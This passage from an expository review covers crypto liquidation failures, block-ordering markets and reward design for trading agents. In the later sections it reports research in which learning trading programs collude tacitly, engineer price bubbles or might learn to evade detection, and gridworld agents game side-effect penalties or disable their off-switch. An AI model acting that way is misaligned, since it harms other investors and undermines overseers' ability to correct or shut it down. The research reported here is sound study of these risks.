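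*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reports that bidders took about $8 million of collateral almost for free. Qin and colleagues estimate that MakerDAO's liquidators made $13.13 million in all of March. That is more than the total value reported for the 12 March auctions, so part of it must come from other days or different valuations.

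The liquidations also made it more expensive to escape liquidation, because borrowers needed Dai to close their loans and their purchases drove up its price. According to *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019, later updated), they paid premiums of about 10%, so clearing a debt of 1,000 Dai cost roughly $1,100. MakerDAO was left with too little collateral and had to sell new tokens to cover the gap, as *While Stability Lasts* (2020) describes.

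Researchers disagree about what caused the congestion. Qin and colleagues attribute it to the price collapse and say that the liquidation bots failed to respond properly. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) claims that attackers deliberately flooded the network with worthless low-fee transactions. This explanation is incomplete, because block producers had a strong incentive to choose transactions with higher fees. In either case, the delay led to a loss because the auction accepted a bid of zero.

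MakerDAO first lengthened its auctions to six hours and later replaced them. *StableSims* (2022) describes the new design, in which the price starts high, based on the price feed, and falls until somebody accepts it. If the price falls too far, the auction has to restart at a fresh price. A lone bidder can no longer win with an opening bid near zero. But if congestion keeps every bidder away, the collateral still goes unsold while its value falls. The auction also now depends on the price feed being right.

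### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

By 2025 far more borrowed money was at stake in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader deposits collateral, called margin, and can take a position up to 125 times as large, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025). Most trading is on exchanges run by companies, such as Binance, but some is on exchanges with public records, such as Hyperliquid.

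On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China. Bitcoin fell by more than 12%, and the data firm CoinGlass called the liquidations that followed the largest in crypto history (Bloomberg, *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations*, 2025). The usual figure for the positions liquidated is $19 billion.

The total is disputed. *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, a report by the data vendor Amberdata, counts $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next morning, including $6.93 billion in the 40 minutes from 20:50. According to the industry site Proof of Talk, a Financial Stability Institute paper treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges restrict how many liquidations they report each second. Binance has also stopped publishing its detailed liquidation files (*Where does the criticality live?*, 2026), so researchers have to infer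 much of what happened there.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain reaction as subcritical, meaning that its feedback gain was below 1. Even so, a gain of 0.8 would make total selling five times the first wave. The paper measures forced sales directly for only this cascade, one of the seven it studies, because its trade-by-trade records begin in May 2025.

Binance blames the October 10 crash on excessive leverage and says that firms which normally supply liquidity pulled back because of their risk protocols, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Comments on October 10 Crypto Market Flash Crash* (2026). If so, rules that protected each firm removed buyers just as the exchanges' rules were forcing sales.

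### Whose price should the feed use?

Some Binance customers used USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, as collateral. USDe fell below $0.66 on Binance while its price barely moved on other platforms, such as Curve. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* explains that Binance valued collateral at the prices on its own exchange. A customer with 10,000 USDe therefore had about $10,000 of margin at Curve's price but only $6,600 at Binance's, and could lose a position that was sound at prices elsewhere because Binance's liquidation rule relied on the price in one disrupted market.

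HackerNoon's *What the October 2025 Flash Crash Taught Us About Liquidations*, an article by a Curve developer, argues that this faulty feed triggered the entire crash. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* says that the market reached its low at 21:20–21:21 UTC and that USDe fell severely only after 21:36.

Both have an interest in the answer, but the timing supports Binance's account. Amberdata puts the worst minute of liquidations at 21:15, about twenty minutes before USDe fell severely. The feed probably caused a second round of unnecessary liquidations without causing the crash. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation.

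Binance also changed how it values wrapped tokens, which represent a claim on another asset. Oramas (2025), in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*, reports that it now uses the rate at which a token converts into that asset instead of the token's market price. This prevents a brief lack of buyers from triggering liquidations. However, if holders can't convert a token, its official conversion rate will stay high while the collateral loses value, and liquidation will come too late.

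### Closing the winners' positions

Liquidation can fail even when the price feed is accurate. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 on a rising price. The exchange plans to close the position if the price falls 9%, which would leave $100 of the deposit. If the price falls 12% before anyone buys the position, the loss is $1,200, and the exchange is $200 short of what it owes the winning traders.

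When such shortfalls exceed an exchange's insurance fund, the exchange can turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions by force. Nearly all exchanges rank these positions by profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-ranked first. On 10 October, Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

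The rule protects the exchange's solvency, but it applies regardless of why a trader held the winning position. A firm that owns coins may bet on a falling price as a hedge, so that gains on the bet offset losses on the coins. If the exchange closes the bet during a crash, the firm is exposed to further losses on its coins. It may then sell its coins or place the bet again elsewhere, and either would add to the selling. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* advises firms that hedge with these contracts to check an exchange's rules for forced closure first.

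Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, estimates that Hyperliquid's losing traders left a deficit of about $100 million, and that its rule took $45.0–51.7 million more from winners than was needed. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) gives much larger figures, with a deficit of $304.5 million and $704.6 million taken from winners. Chitra revised his method after critics pointed out that an earlier version counted winners' deposits as well as their profits, so the lower estimate is more credible but not settled. He also suggests that Binance used forced closures far more excessively. Nobody outside Binance can check this, because only Hyperliquid's records are public enough to reconstruct each decision, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

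The ranking can also treat similar traders very differently. If the shortfall is $100 and two winners have profits of $100 and $99, the rule may take everything from the first and nothing from the second. Chitra proves that a proportional rule, which would take about $50 from each, is the only one that meets his conditions for fairness. He also proves that no rule can fully achieve solvency, fairness and revenue for the exchange at the same time. The proportional rule would still break up hedges.

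### Selling places in a block

Liquidators and many other traders compete to act first. On Ethereum, whoever produces a block decides which transactions go into it and in what order. Miners did this until September 2022, and validators, who lock up ETH as a deposit, have done it since. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit miners could take from programs on the blockchain, for instance by choosing the order of transactions.

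Anyone can see a publicly submitted transaction while it waits to be included in a block, which makes a sandwich trade possible. In an invented example without fees, a program holds $100,000 and 780 tokens and trades with anyone, setting its price so that the product of the two quantities is always 78 million. A trader who pays in $30,000 should receive 180 tokens. A bot detects her order and pays to have its own trades placed just before and just after it.

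| Trade | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 780 |
| Bot buys 130 tokens for $20,000 | 120,000 | 650 |
| Trader buys 130 tokens for $30,000 | 150,000 | 520 |
| Bot sells 130 tokens for $30,000 | 120,000 | 650 |

The bot makes $10,000, and the trader gets 50 fewer tokens. She can protect herself by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept. If she sets it at 171, the bot can make at most about $1,900. A higher minimum would reduce the bot's profit further, but her order would fail more often when the price moved for ordinary reasons.

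A block producer that sells places to the highest bidder uses the fee as a proxy for a transaction's value. This is reasonable for most users, but the bot would pay up to $10,000 for its two places only because it profits from the trader's loss, which the auction doesn't count.

### The bidding wars in "Flash Boys 2.0"

Daian and colleagues recorded bids on Ethereum's network for nine months. They focused on arbitrage, in which a bot buys a token from one party and sells it to another at a higher price within a single transaction. On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots raced to exploit the offer and submitted 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds.

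The opening bid was 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation, and the winning bid, about five seconds later, was 134 gwei. The bots kept bidding, up to 8,856 gwei, but those bids came too late to count. The winner took in about $267 and paid a fee of $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for a transaction that failed but still took up space in the block.

Bots competed for arbitrage trades but still kept most of the revenue. The median profit across 138,948 trades was 65% of revenue. In contested cases, many bots came to raise their bids by 12.5% at a time, the smallest increase that common software allowed. Daian and colleagues interpret this as cooperation without explicit agreement.

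The larger concern in "Flash Boys 2.0" is the security of the blockchain itself. A miner normally earns most by adding a block to the end of the record. If an old block contains enough extractable value, a miner may earn more by rewriting it and taking that value. "Flash Boys 2.0" calls this a time-bandit attack and argues that arbitrage profits and bots' fees were already large enough to make it feasible. Such an attack would harm everyone who relied on a payment being final, including people who had never used an exchange. The paper showed that the incentive existed, which is weaker evidence than an observed attack.

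### Separating builders from proposers

Ethereum's validators now mostly leave transaction ordering to specialists. Under proposer-builder separation, companies called builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them published. The validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, normally takes the highest bid. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) reports that this arrangement produced over 92.5% of blocks as of December 2025.

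Proposer-builder separation was meant to stop value extraction from favouring large validators that could afford their own trading teams. A small validator can now collect the winning bid without any trading software. Bots can also bid to builders privately, and a builder can drop losing bids before they take up space in a block.

The separation moved the concentration from validators to builders, whose market has become rigid and centralised, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*. One reason may be that some transactions reach only one or a few builders. Suppose two builders can each earn 1 ETH from public transactions, and one of them also receives private transactions worth 0.2 ETH. That builder can bid 1.01 ETH, win every block and keep 0.19 ETH. Users who want their transactions recorded quickly then have a reason to send them to that builder, which increases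 its advantage.

Separation doesn't remove the trader's loss in the sandwich either, and may only change who profits. In Daian and colleagues' model, bots that bid secretly offer almost all their profit, whereas open bidding lets them keep much of it. A private auction can therefore pass most of the $10,000 to builders and proposers while the trader still gets 130 tokens. She could hide her order from bots watching the public network by sending it privately to a builder, but she would then have to trust the builder not to exploit it.

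### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum has been more successful at pricing congestion. Under EIP-1559, a change it adopted in August 2021, every transaction pays a base fee per unit of computation, which Ethereum calls gas. Each block has a target for the gas it uses, set at half the maximum, and the base fee for the next block is

new fee = old fee × [1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) ÷ target].

If the base fee is 20 gwei, a full block raises it to 22.5, an empty one lowers it to 17.5, and one that meets the target leaves it unchanged. After ten full blocks, or two minutes at the present rate, it reaches about 65 gwei. A higher fee discourages use, so the adjustment dampens surges in demand, unlike a liquidation cascade, in which forced sales trigger more forced sales. Ethereum destroys the base fee instead of paying it to validators, so they can't profit from raising it by filling blocks with their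 own transactions. Users can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner.

The base fee resembles road tolls that charge drivers for delaying others, but the protocol raises or lowers it until use returns to the target, without calculating anyone's delay.

*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared transactions before and after the change. Users waited less, and those in the same block paid more similar prices. The overall level of fees and the security of the blockchain changed little. Waiting times were significantly longer when the price of ETH was more volatile, which is when borrowers and liquidators most need to act quickly.

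The base fee charges only for gas, so a harmful trade costs the same as a harmless one that uses the same amount. If the bot's two trades in the sandwich use 300,000 units of gas at 20 gwei, the base fee is 0.006 ETH, or $21 when ETH is at $3,500. A tenfold rise would still leave the bot with nearly all of its $10,000. The base fee also does not determine the order of transactions within a block, so bots can still compete for position through tips and private payments.

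Pricing congestion can also make it harder for borrowers to avoid liquidation. HackerNoon's article reports that fees on Ethereum passed 500 gwei on 10 October 2025. At that price, a transaction that used 200,000 units of gas to add collateral to a loan would cost 0.1 ETH, or $350 at the same exchange rate. A borrower with $10,500 of collateral might pay that to save the position, but for someone with $500 of collateral, the fee would be more than the loss from liquidation.

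## Trading systems trained on profit: learned collusion and bubbles

The programmers who write sandwich bots know that the profit comes from another trader's loss. A trading program that learns from its own results can develop such a strategy without anyone designing it, because its reward is based on its profit and doesn't include the harm to other traders.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical reward for such a program as its return divided by the volatility of prices, R = r/σ. The formula leaves out how accurate prices are, how cheaply other people can trade and how stable the market is. If a program's trades doubled both volatility and its own return, its reward would stay the same.

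Profit is often a reasonable proxy for accurate prices. A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced buys it, which moves the price closer to the asset's value. But she earns money only on the remaining gap between price and value, so informed traders as a group earn more if they leave some of that gap open, which competition normally prevents.

### Why holding back pays

Suppose two speculators learn that an asset priced at $100 will pay out $112. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

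| Behaviour | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $108 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $106 | $18 each |
| Only the first holds back | 3 and 4.5 | $107.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Buying four each is the Nash equilibrium. If both hold back, the price reflects half the news instead of two thirds, and the people who sell to them lose $36 in total instead of $32.

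Each speculator is tempted to cheat by buying 4.5 units, which earns an extra $2.25. But if the other responds by competing, both earn $2 less per round than before. Two rounds of competition therefore cost the cheater more than the cheating gained, provided the speculators care enough about future profit. People usually need to talk to arrange such restraint. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs could reach the same restraint without communicating.

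### The simulated market

Their model extends one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In every round, participants trade a new asset that pays out at the end of the round:

- a few speculators know exactly what the asset will pay
- noise traders place random orders, which help to hide the speculators' orders
- other investors ignore the news and buy more when the price is lower
- a market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which, and sets a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding inventory

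Dou and colleagues first solved the model for rational speculators, which gave them two benchmarks: the profit from competing and the profit of a perfect cartel. They then replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, as the AI investors in the fund-run experiment did. Here the estimate for each trade also counts the profit that the trade may lead to later:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation).

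The forgetting rate α sets the weight of the latest result, and ρ sets the weight of future profit. A situation consists of the value of the current asset and the value and price of the previous one. As before, random experiments become rarer during training. The programs receive no information about their opponents and cannot send messages.

Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned more than they would have by competing. They reached this result by two different routes.

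### Threats triggered by price

The first route to collusion appears when there is little noise trading and many investors ignore the news. Early in training, aggressive trades earn high profits against opponents that act at random. As random choices become rarer, all the programs trade aggressively and profits fall. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that cautious trades earn more after a round in which the price responded only moderately to the news. Once they all trade cautiously after such a round, the next price also responds moderately, which leads them to trade cautiously again.

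After a strong price response, aggressive trading still earns the most, so the programs return to it for a time. This acts as a punishment, although nobody programmed one. In the example, the programs would trade cautiously for another round after a price of $106, but would start competing after a price of $107.50.

The threat works only if speculators can detect cheating from prices. In the example, cheating moves the price by $1.50, which stands out if noise traders usually move it by 20 cents but not if they usually move it by $10. There must also be enough investors who ignore news. Otherwise, speculators must trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and prices then contain too little information to expose cheating.

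### A learning error that raises profits

When prices are too noisy for threats to work, the programs can still earn excess profits by making the same kind of mistake as the fund-run investors, which gave up a good option after bad luck. Suppose an aggressive trade earns 20 on average, a cautious one earns 18, and α is 0.1. In one unlucky round, noise traders buy alongside the program and push up the price, and its aggressive trade loses 60. The estimate for aggressive trading falls from 20 to 12. The program switches to cautious trades, and without new results from aggressive ones, the error persists. A lucky profit of 100 would raise the estimate to 28, but the program would keep trading aggressively, and later results would bring the estimate back towards 20.

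Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on aggressive trades, whose results vary most. Unlike the fund-run investors, whose mistake made them poorer, speculators become richer, because each gains when the others are too cautious. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

| | Price threats | Learning error |
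|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profit | More collusion | Little change |
| Main losers | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The last row comes from a March 2025 version of the paper, in which Dou and colleagues also found that faster forgetting increases the profits from the learning error. A later summary, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), reports collusion when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between. A regulator who reduced noise in a noisy market could weaken the high-noise form of collusion but, if noise fell far enough, make the low-noise form possible.

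Both routes harm the market in the same ways. Prices reflect less of the speculators' information and stray further from what assets are worth, and liquidity falls. Liquidity probably falls partly because speculators place small orders on big news, so the market maker has to treat each order as a stronger signal and move the price further. The harm grows with the speculators' excess profit.

### Programs that plan a bubble

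In that market every asset lasts for one round, so nobody can push up a price and sell later. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a second study, with Goldstein and Ji, of a market where this is possible. In it, a few informed speculators trade with trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and with arbitrageurs, who have too few resources to correct prices fully. The speculators' learning algorithm includes a planning module, which predicts how a trade now will change later opportunities.

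An invented example shows why a bubble can be profitable. An asset trades at $100 but is now worth $104. Two speculators buy four units each. Every net unit bought moves the price by $1, and trend followers trade 0.75 units for every dollar of the last price change.

| Round | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 8 | – | $108.00 |
| 2 | Hold | Buy 6 | $114.00 |
| 3 | Hold | Buy 4.5 | $118.50 |
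| 4 | Sell 8 | Buy 3.4 | $113.90 |
| 5 | – | Sell 3.5 | $110.40 |

The speculators pay $108 for an asset they know is worth $104, and make about $23.50 each because the trend followers pay even more. The price keeps falling after round 5 until someone who knows what the asset is worth buys it.

Dou identifies two obstacles to such a plan. First, speculators are tempted to abandon it once the bubble is large. In the example, a speculator who sells in round 3 while her partner waits makes $26 and leaves the partner with $11.50. If both sell in round 3, they make only $10 each. Second, speculators can hardly punish a defector when no large bubble has formed.

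The planning programs overcame both obstacles in simulation, using more elaborate price triggers and no communication. When trend following was strong, they learned to create bubbles in both directions and profit from unwinding them. In one case Goldstein shows, the asset's value rises, the programs drive its price well above that value, and the price then falls back to it. His presentation slides describe the fall as "crash-like". Neither the reactive programs nor competing speculators produced this pattern, so the more capable learner did different and more serious harm here.

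Learning does not always have this effect. Aldridge and Krawciw describe another 2026 study by Dou and colleagues, in which learning arbitrageurs received imprecise signals about a bubble. Depending on the market, they either failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices, or learned to ride the bubble together.

### How far the simulations apply

Dou and colleagues present their experiments as a qualitative proof of concept. The collusion paper was under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, and Goldstein describes both that paper and the planning study as work in progress.

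A table of estimates is much simpler than the software a large trading firm could build. This difference matters most for the learning error, which better exploration or slower forgetting should reduce. Dou and colleagues reply that traders may choose not to upgrade, because rivals would copy the improvement and everyone's profits would shrink. That reply is unconvincing for a market that new firms can enter, since a newcomer has no collusive profit to protect. A firm might also gain a great deal before its rivals caught up. Better software would do less to prevent price threats, which rational speculators could also sustain. The planning study suggests that it can also make new forms of coordination possible.

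Q-learning also needs many rounds of training under stable conditions, while real markets change as their firms, rules and assets do. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but programs trained separately might not coordinate when they traded in the same market. In the collusion experiments, all the speculators used the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps collusion but is not essential, and that real firms' programs may become similar if they are built on the same underlying models.

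Language models may not need long training to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Prices settled above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high they went. The experiment weakens the objection about long training, but it involved sellers pricing ordinary goods, not traders with private information.

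The number of traders is a more serious limit. With ten speculators in the first example, each would earn $3.60 by holding back and $10.89 by cheating, compared with $1.19 under competition. It would take four rounds of punishment instead of two to outweigh the gain from cheating. Collusion is therefore more plausible in a market where a few firms have the best information than in one with many equally informed traders.

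Nobody has demonstrated either form of collusion in a live financial market. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. He also argues that the simulations should predict real behaviour well because AI agents, unlike people in a laboratory, do not know they are in an experiment. This removes one reason for them to act differently, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one in its number of traders, stability or variety of software.

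The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns. Petrol prices are also public, so a station can detect a rival's price cut much more easily than a trader can detect a rival's trade.

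Autonomous trading may also still be uncommon. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. But reinforcement learning is already in use on one large exchange. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it.

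### Hall's argument about shocks

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a related danger in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Each trader seeks the highest return, while the public wants a stable and efficient market, and Hall warned that these goals can diverge when a powerful optimiser pursues only returns.

Hall imagined two trading programs. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. "Flo" predicts other people's orders. If Flo predicts more selling, it sells even an underpriced asset, which pushes the price further below its value. Hall worried that Flo would learn that instability brings its largest profits, and so learn to make shocks worse. For example, if a 1% fall in price would force leveraged funds to sell, a program could sell first, helping to cause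 the fall, and then buy back from the funds at a lower price.

A tendency to amplify shocks might stay hidden on ordinary days, when there are none to amplify, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. Hall offered the argument as a thought experiment and said he saw nothing of the kind in markets at the time. His evidence included an earlier version of the collusion experiments, in which profits sometimes came close to those of a full cartel. The planning study has since supported the argument more directly in simulation, where its programs turned a modest rise in value into a bubble.

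In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

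### Training on the rulebook

In his 2024 speech, Hall proposed training trading agents to follow the rules on market conduct. He took the idea from the AI company Anthropic, which in 2022 described training a language model to revise its answers according to a written "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent's constitution to include their rulebook. Each firm would adapt the training to its own model, repeat it so that the model retained the rules, and correct any behaviour that differed from what the regulator intended.

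He also wanted firms to test whether an agent had learned compliance as a goal or had only learned to avoid detection. They would run it in simulated markets with other agents and look for shocks that it amplified. They would also keep internal loss limits and a kill switch.

Training agents to follow a rulebook is better suited to preventing bubbles than quiet collusion. Existing rules prohibit many ways of creating a false price, so an agent that followed their intent should refuse to inflate a price to sell to trend followers. But no ordinary conduct rule requires a speculator to buy four units instead of three. An agent could obey every rule and still learn that restraint is profitable, because the training leaves the reward for restraint unchanged.

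### Laws that look for agreement or intent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, also covers collusion in financial markets. It applies to agreements, and Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. This makes sense for human cartels, because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking, but it fails when programs reach the same result by reacting to prices.

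In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argued that "collusion" is the wrong word. He counted 322 uses of it and its variants in the paper, and asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is strongest against the learning error, where each program merely underestimates a profitable trade. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier research on pricing algorithms might not count this as collusion. They define collusion by its results: traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating. Even if Brown is right about blame, other investors still lose as much.

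Intent is also a problem in laws against manipulation. American securities law prohibits a series of trades that raises a share's price for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. A human trader who planned the bubble in the table would have that purpose. If a program learned the plan, its developer may have intended only to make a profit, and the program stores estimates of profit but no statement of purpose. Aldridge and Krawciw make the same point about governance inside firms, arguing that a review of intent cannot detect coordination that nobody requested.

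One response is to hold the people who deploy a program responsible for what it does. Hall said that British regulators already hold trading managers to conduct requirements, and that a manager who chooses a complex model is responsible for the consequences of its complexity. But a manager cannot approve each trade made by a fast program. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has said that relying on a person to oversee every action of an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

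Another response is to judge conduct by its effects. British market-abuse rules already do this in part. Trades likely to give a misleading signal can breach them without proof of intent, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason. Applying this approach to collusion would require a benchmark for competitive trading. Dou and colleagues can calculate one because they wrote the model and know what every speculator knew. A regulator who sees a firm buy three units doesn't know whether it bought so few because it had learned to collude, was unsure of its information or wanted to limit its risk. A rule strict enough to catch all learned collusion would therefore also catch firms that were only being cautious.

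If several firms bought their trading software from one company, investigators could also examine the contracts. These might support a case for a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a supplier coordinates its customers. Such a case would still be difficult to prove if the supplier neither planned nor knew about the coordination.

Investigators can also rerun a program with different inputs, which they can't do with a human suspect. In the model of Dou and colleagues, the previous asset's price is unrelated to the next asset's value. A program that trades cautiously after a moderate price response and aggressively after a strong one is therefore probably using a price trigger. The test would be less clear in a real market, where an asset's past prices can contain useful information about it. The test would also miss the learning error, because a program that has wrongly given up aggressive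 trades can be equally cautious after any price.

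## Changing the reward to count indirect effects

Laws and tests deal with a trading program after it has learned a harmful strategy. Before training, a designer can also change the reward to count some of the effects it left out. In routing, tolls and difference rewards do this for delay on a network whose traffic the designer can observe. This is harder when the designer doesn't know which effects matter, whom they reach or what would have happened without the program.

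### Penalties on impact

One approach is to penalise any large change to the world, so that nobody has to list the harmful ones. The early work dates from 2018 and 2019 and used gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a reward at every step of

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

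The baseline is a state used for comparison, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty should outweigh the few steps a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, then R(x; y) = γᴺ, with γ just below 1. If there is no route, R is zero. For a current state s and a baseline s′,

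d = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Some earlier safety methods considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they treated breaking a hundred vases as no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Neither move can be exactly undone, so the older measure penalised both equally and the agent chose the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer path. For example, if the corner push makes 30% of all states unreachable and the sideways push makes 2% unreachable, a β of 10 gives penalties of 3 and 0.2. The difference of 2.8 outweighs two extra steps that each reduce the reward by 1.

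Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachability with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They called the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a. If ∅ means doing nothing, the new reward is

task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(∅).

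Suppose an agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three goals by waiting, but 10, 3 and 5 after an action that breaks a machine. The changes add up to 4, which is divided by the total of 20 from waiting and multiplied by a λ of 0.67 to give a penalty of 0.13. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

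The auxiliary goals in the tests were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues explain that an action such as breaking equipment interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi would change that state irreversibly, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it.

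A second option for the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another test, agents could earn a reward by rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell and broke. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. Agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which penalises each change only once. Turner and colleagues tested all three with their own measure.

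| Baseline | Leaves other processes alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Accepts shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first result in the last column may depend on details of the simulation, because Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline did accept shutdown in a similar test.

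The step-by-step baseline can miss delayed effects. In the shutdown test, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With γ at 0.996, an auxiliary goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch immediately and 249 if it waits, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty therefore registers a change of only 1, although the choice is really between 250 and nothing. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing for several more steps. Their successful agents used a perfect model of the gridworld for this simulation, and the version without a model failed the test.

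Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with that baseline, spilling coffee in the car does no harm. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means posting no orders, a program that supplies liquidity to a market could withdraw during a market crash without penalty, although other traders rely on its orders.

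Impact penalties require less knowledge of particular harms but a great deal of knowledge about how the world works. They also measure changes in the agent's own abilities, so they can miss harm to other people. A robot that can easily push a trolley aside receives little penalty for leaving it across a doorway, even though a person in a wheelchair may be unable to get through.

Setting the penalty's weight, λ, is also difficult. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. When λ was above 1, the penalty for this exceeded the reward of 1, and the agent never finished its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after acceptable ones, to keep the rate of bad outcomes near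 a chosen target. This helps only with harms that somebody observes and records as bad.

### Rewards that include other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, objected that an effect can be good for one person and bad for another, so an agent should consider what it does to others. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an additional reward of

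γ × α₂ × the average of V(s′),

where V(s′) is the future reward that someone else can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s′. The average covers different people, or different guesses about one person's goals. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets the weight of other people's prospects, and α₁ does the same for the agent's own reward. If everybody acts at the same time, the agent instead receives a share of the others' rewards at each step.

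They tested the second version in a gridworld where two agents must each make a box in a factory that has only one key. Every step carries a 1-point penalty. The second agent follows fixed rules, while the first learns with α₁ set to 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
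| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a weight of one ninetieth is enough. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

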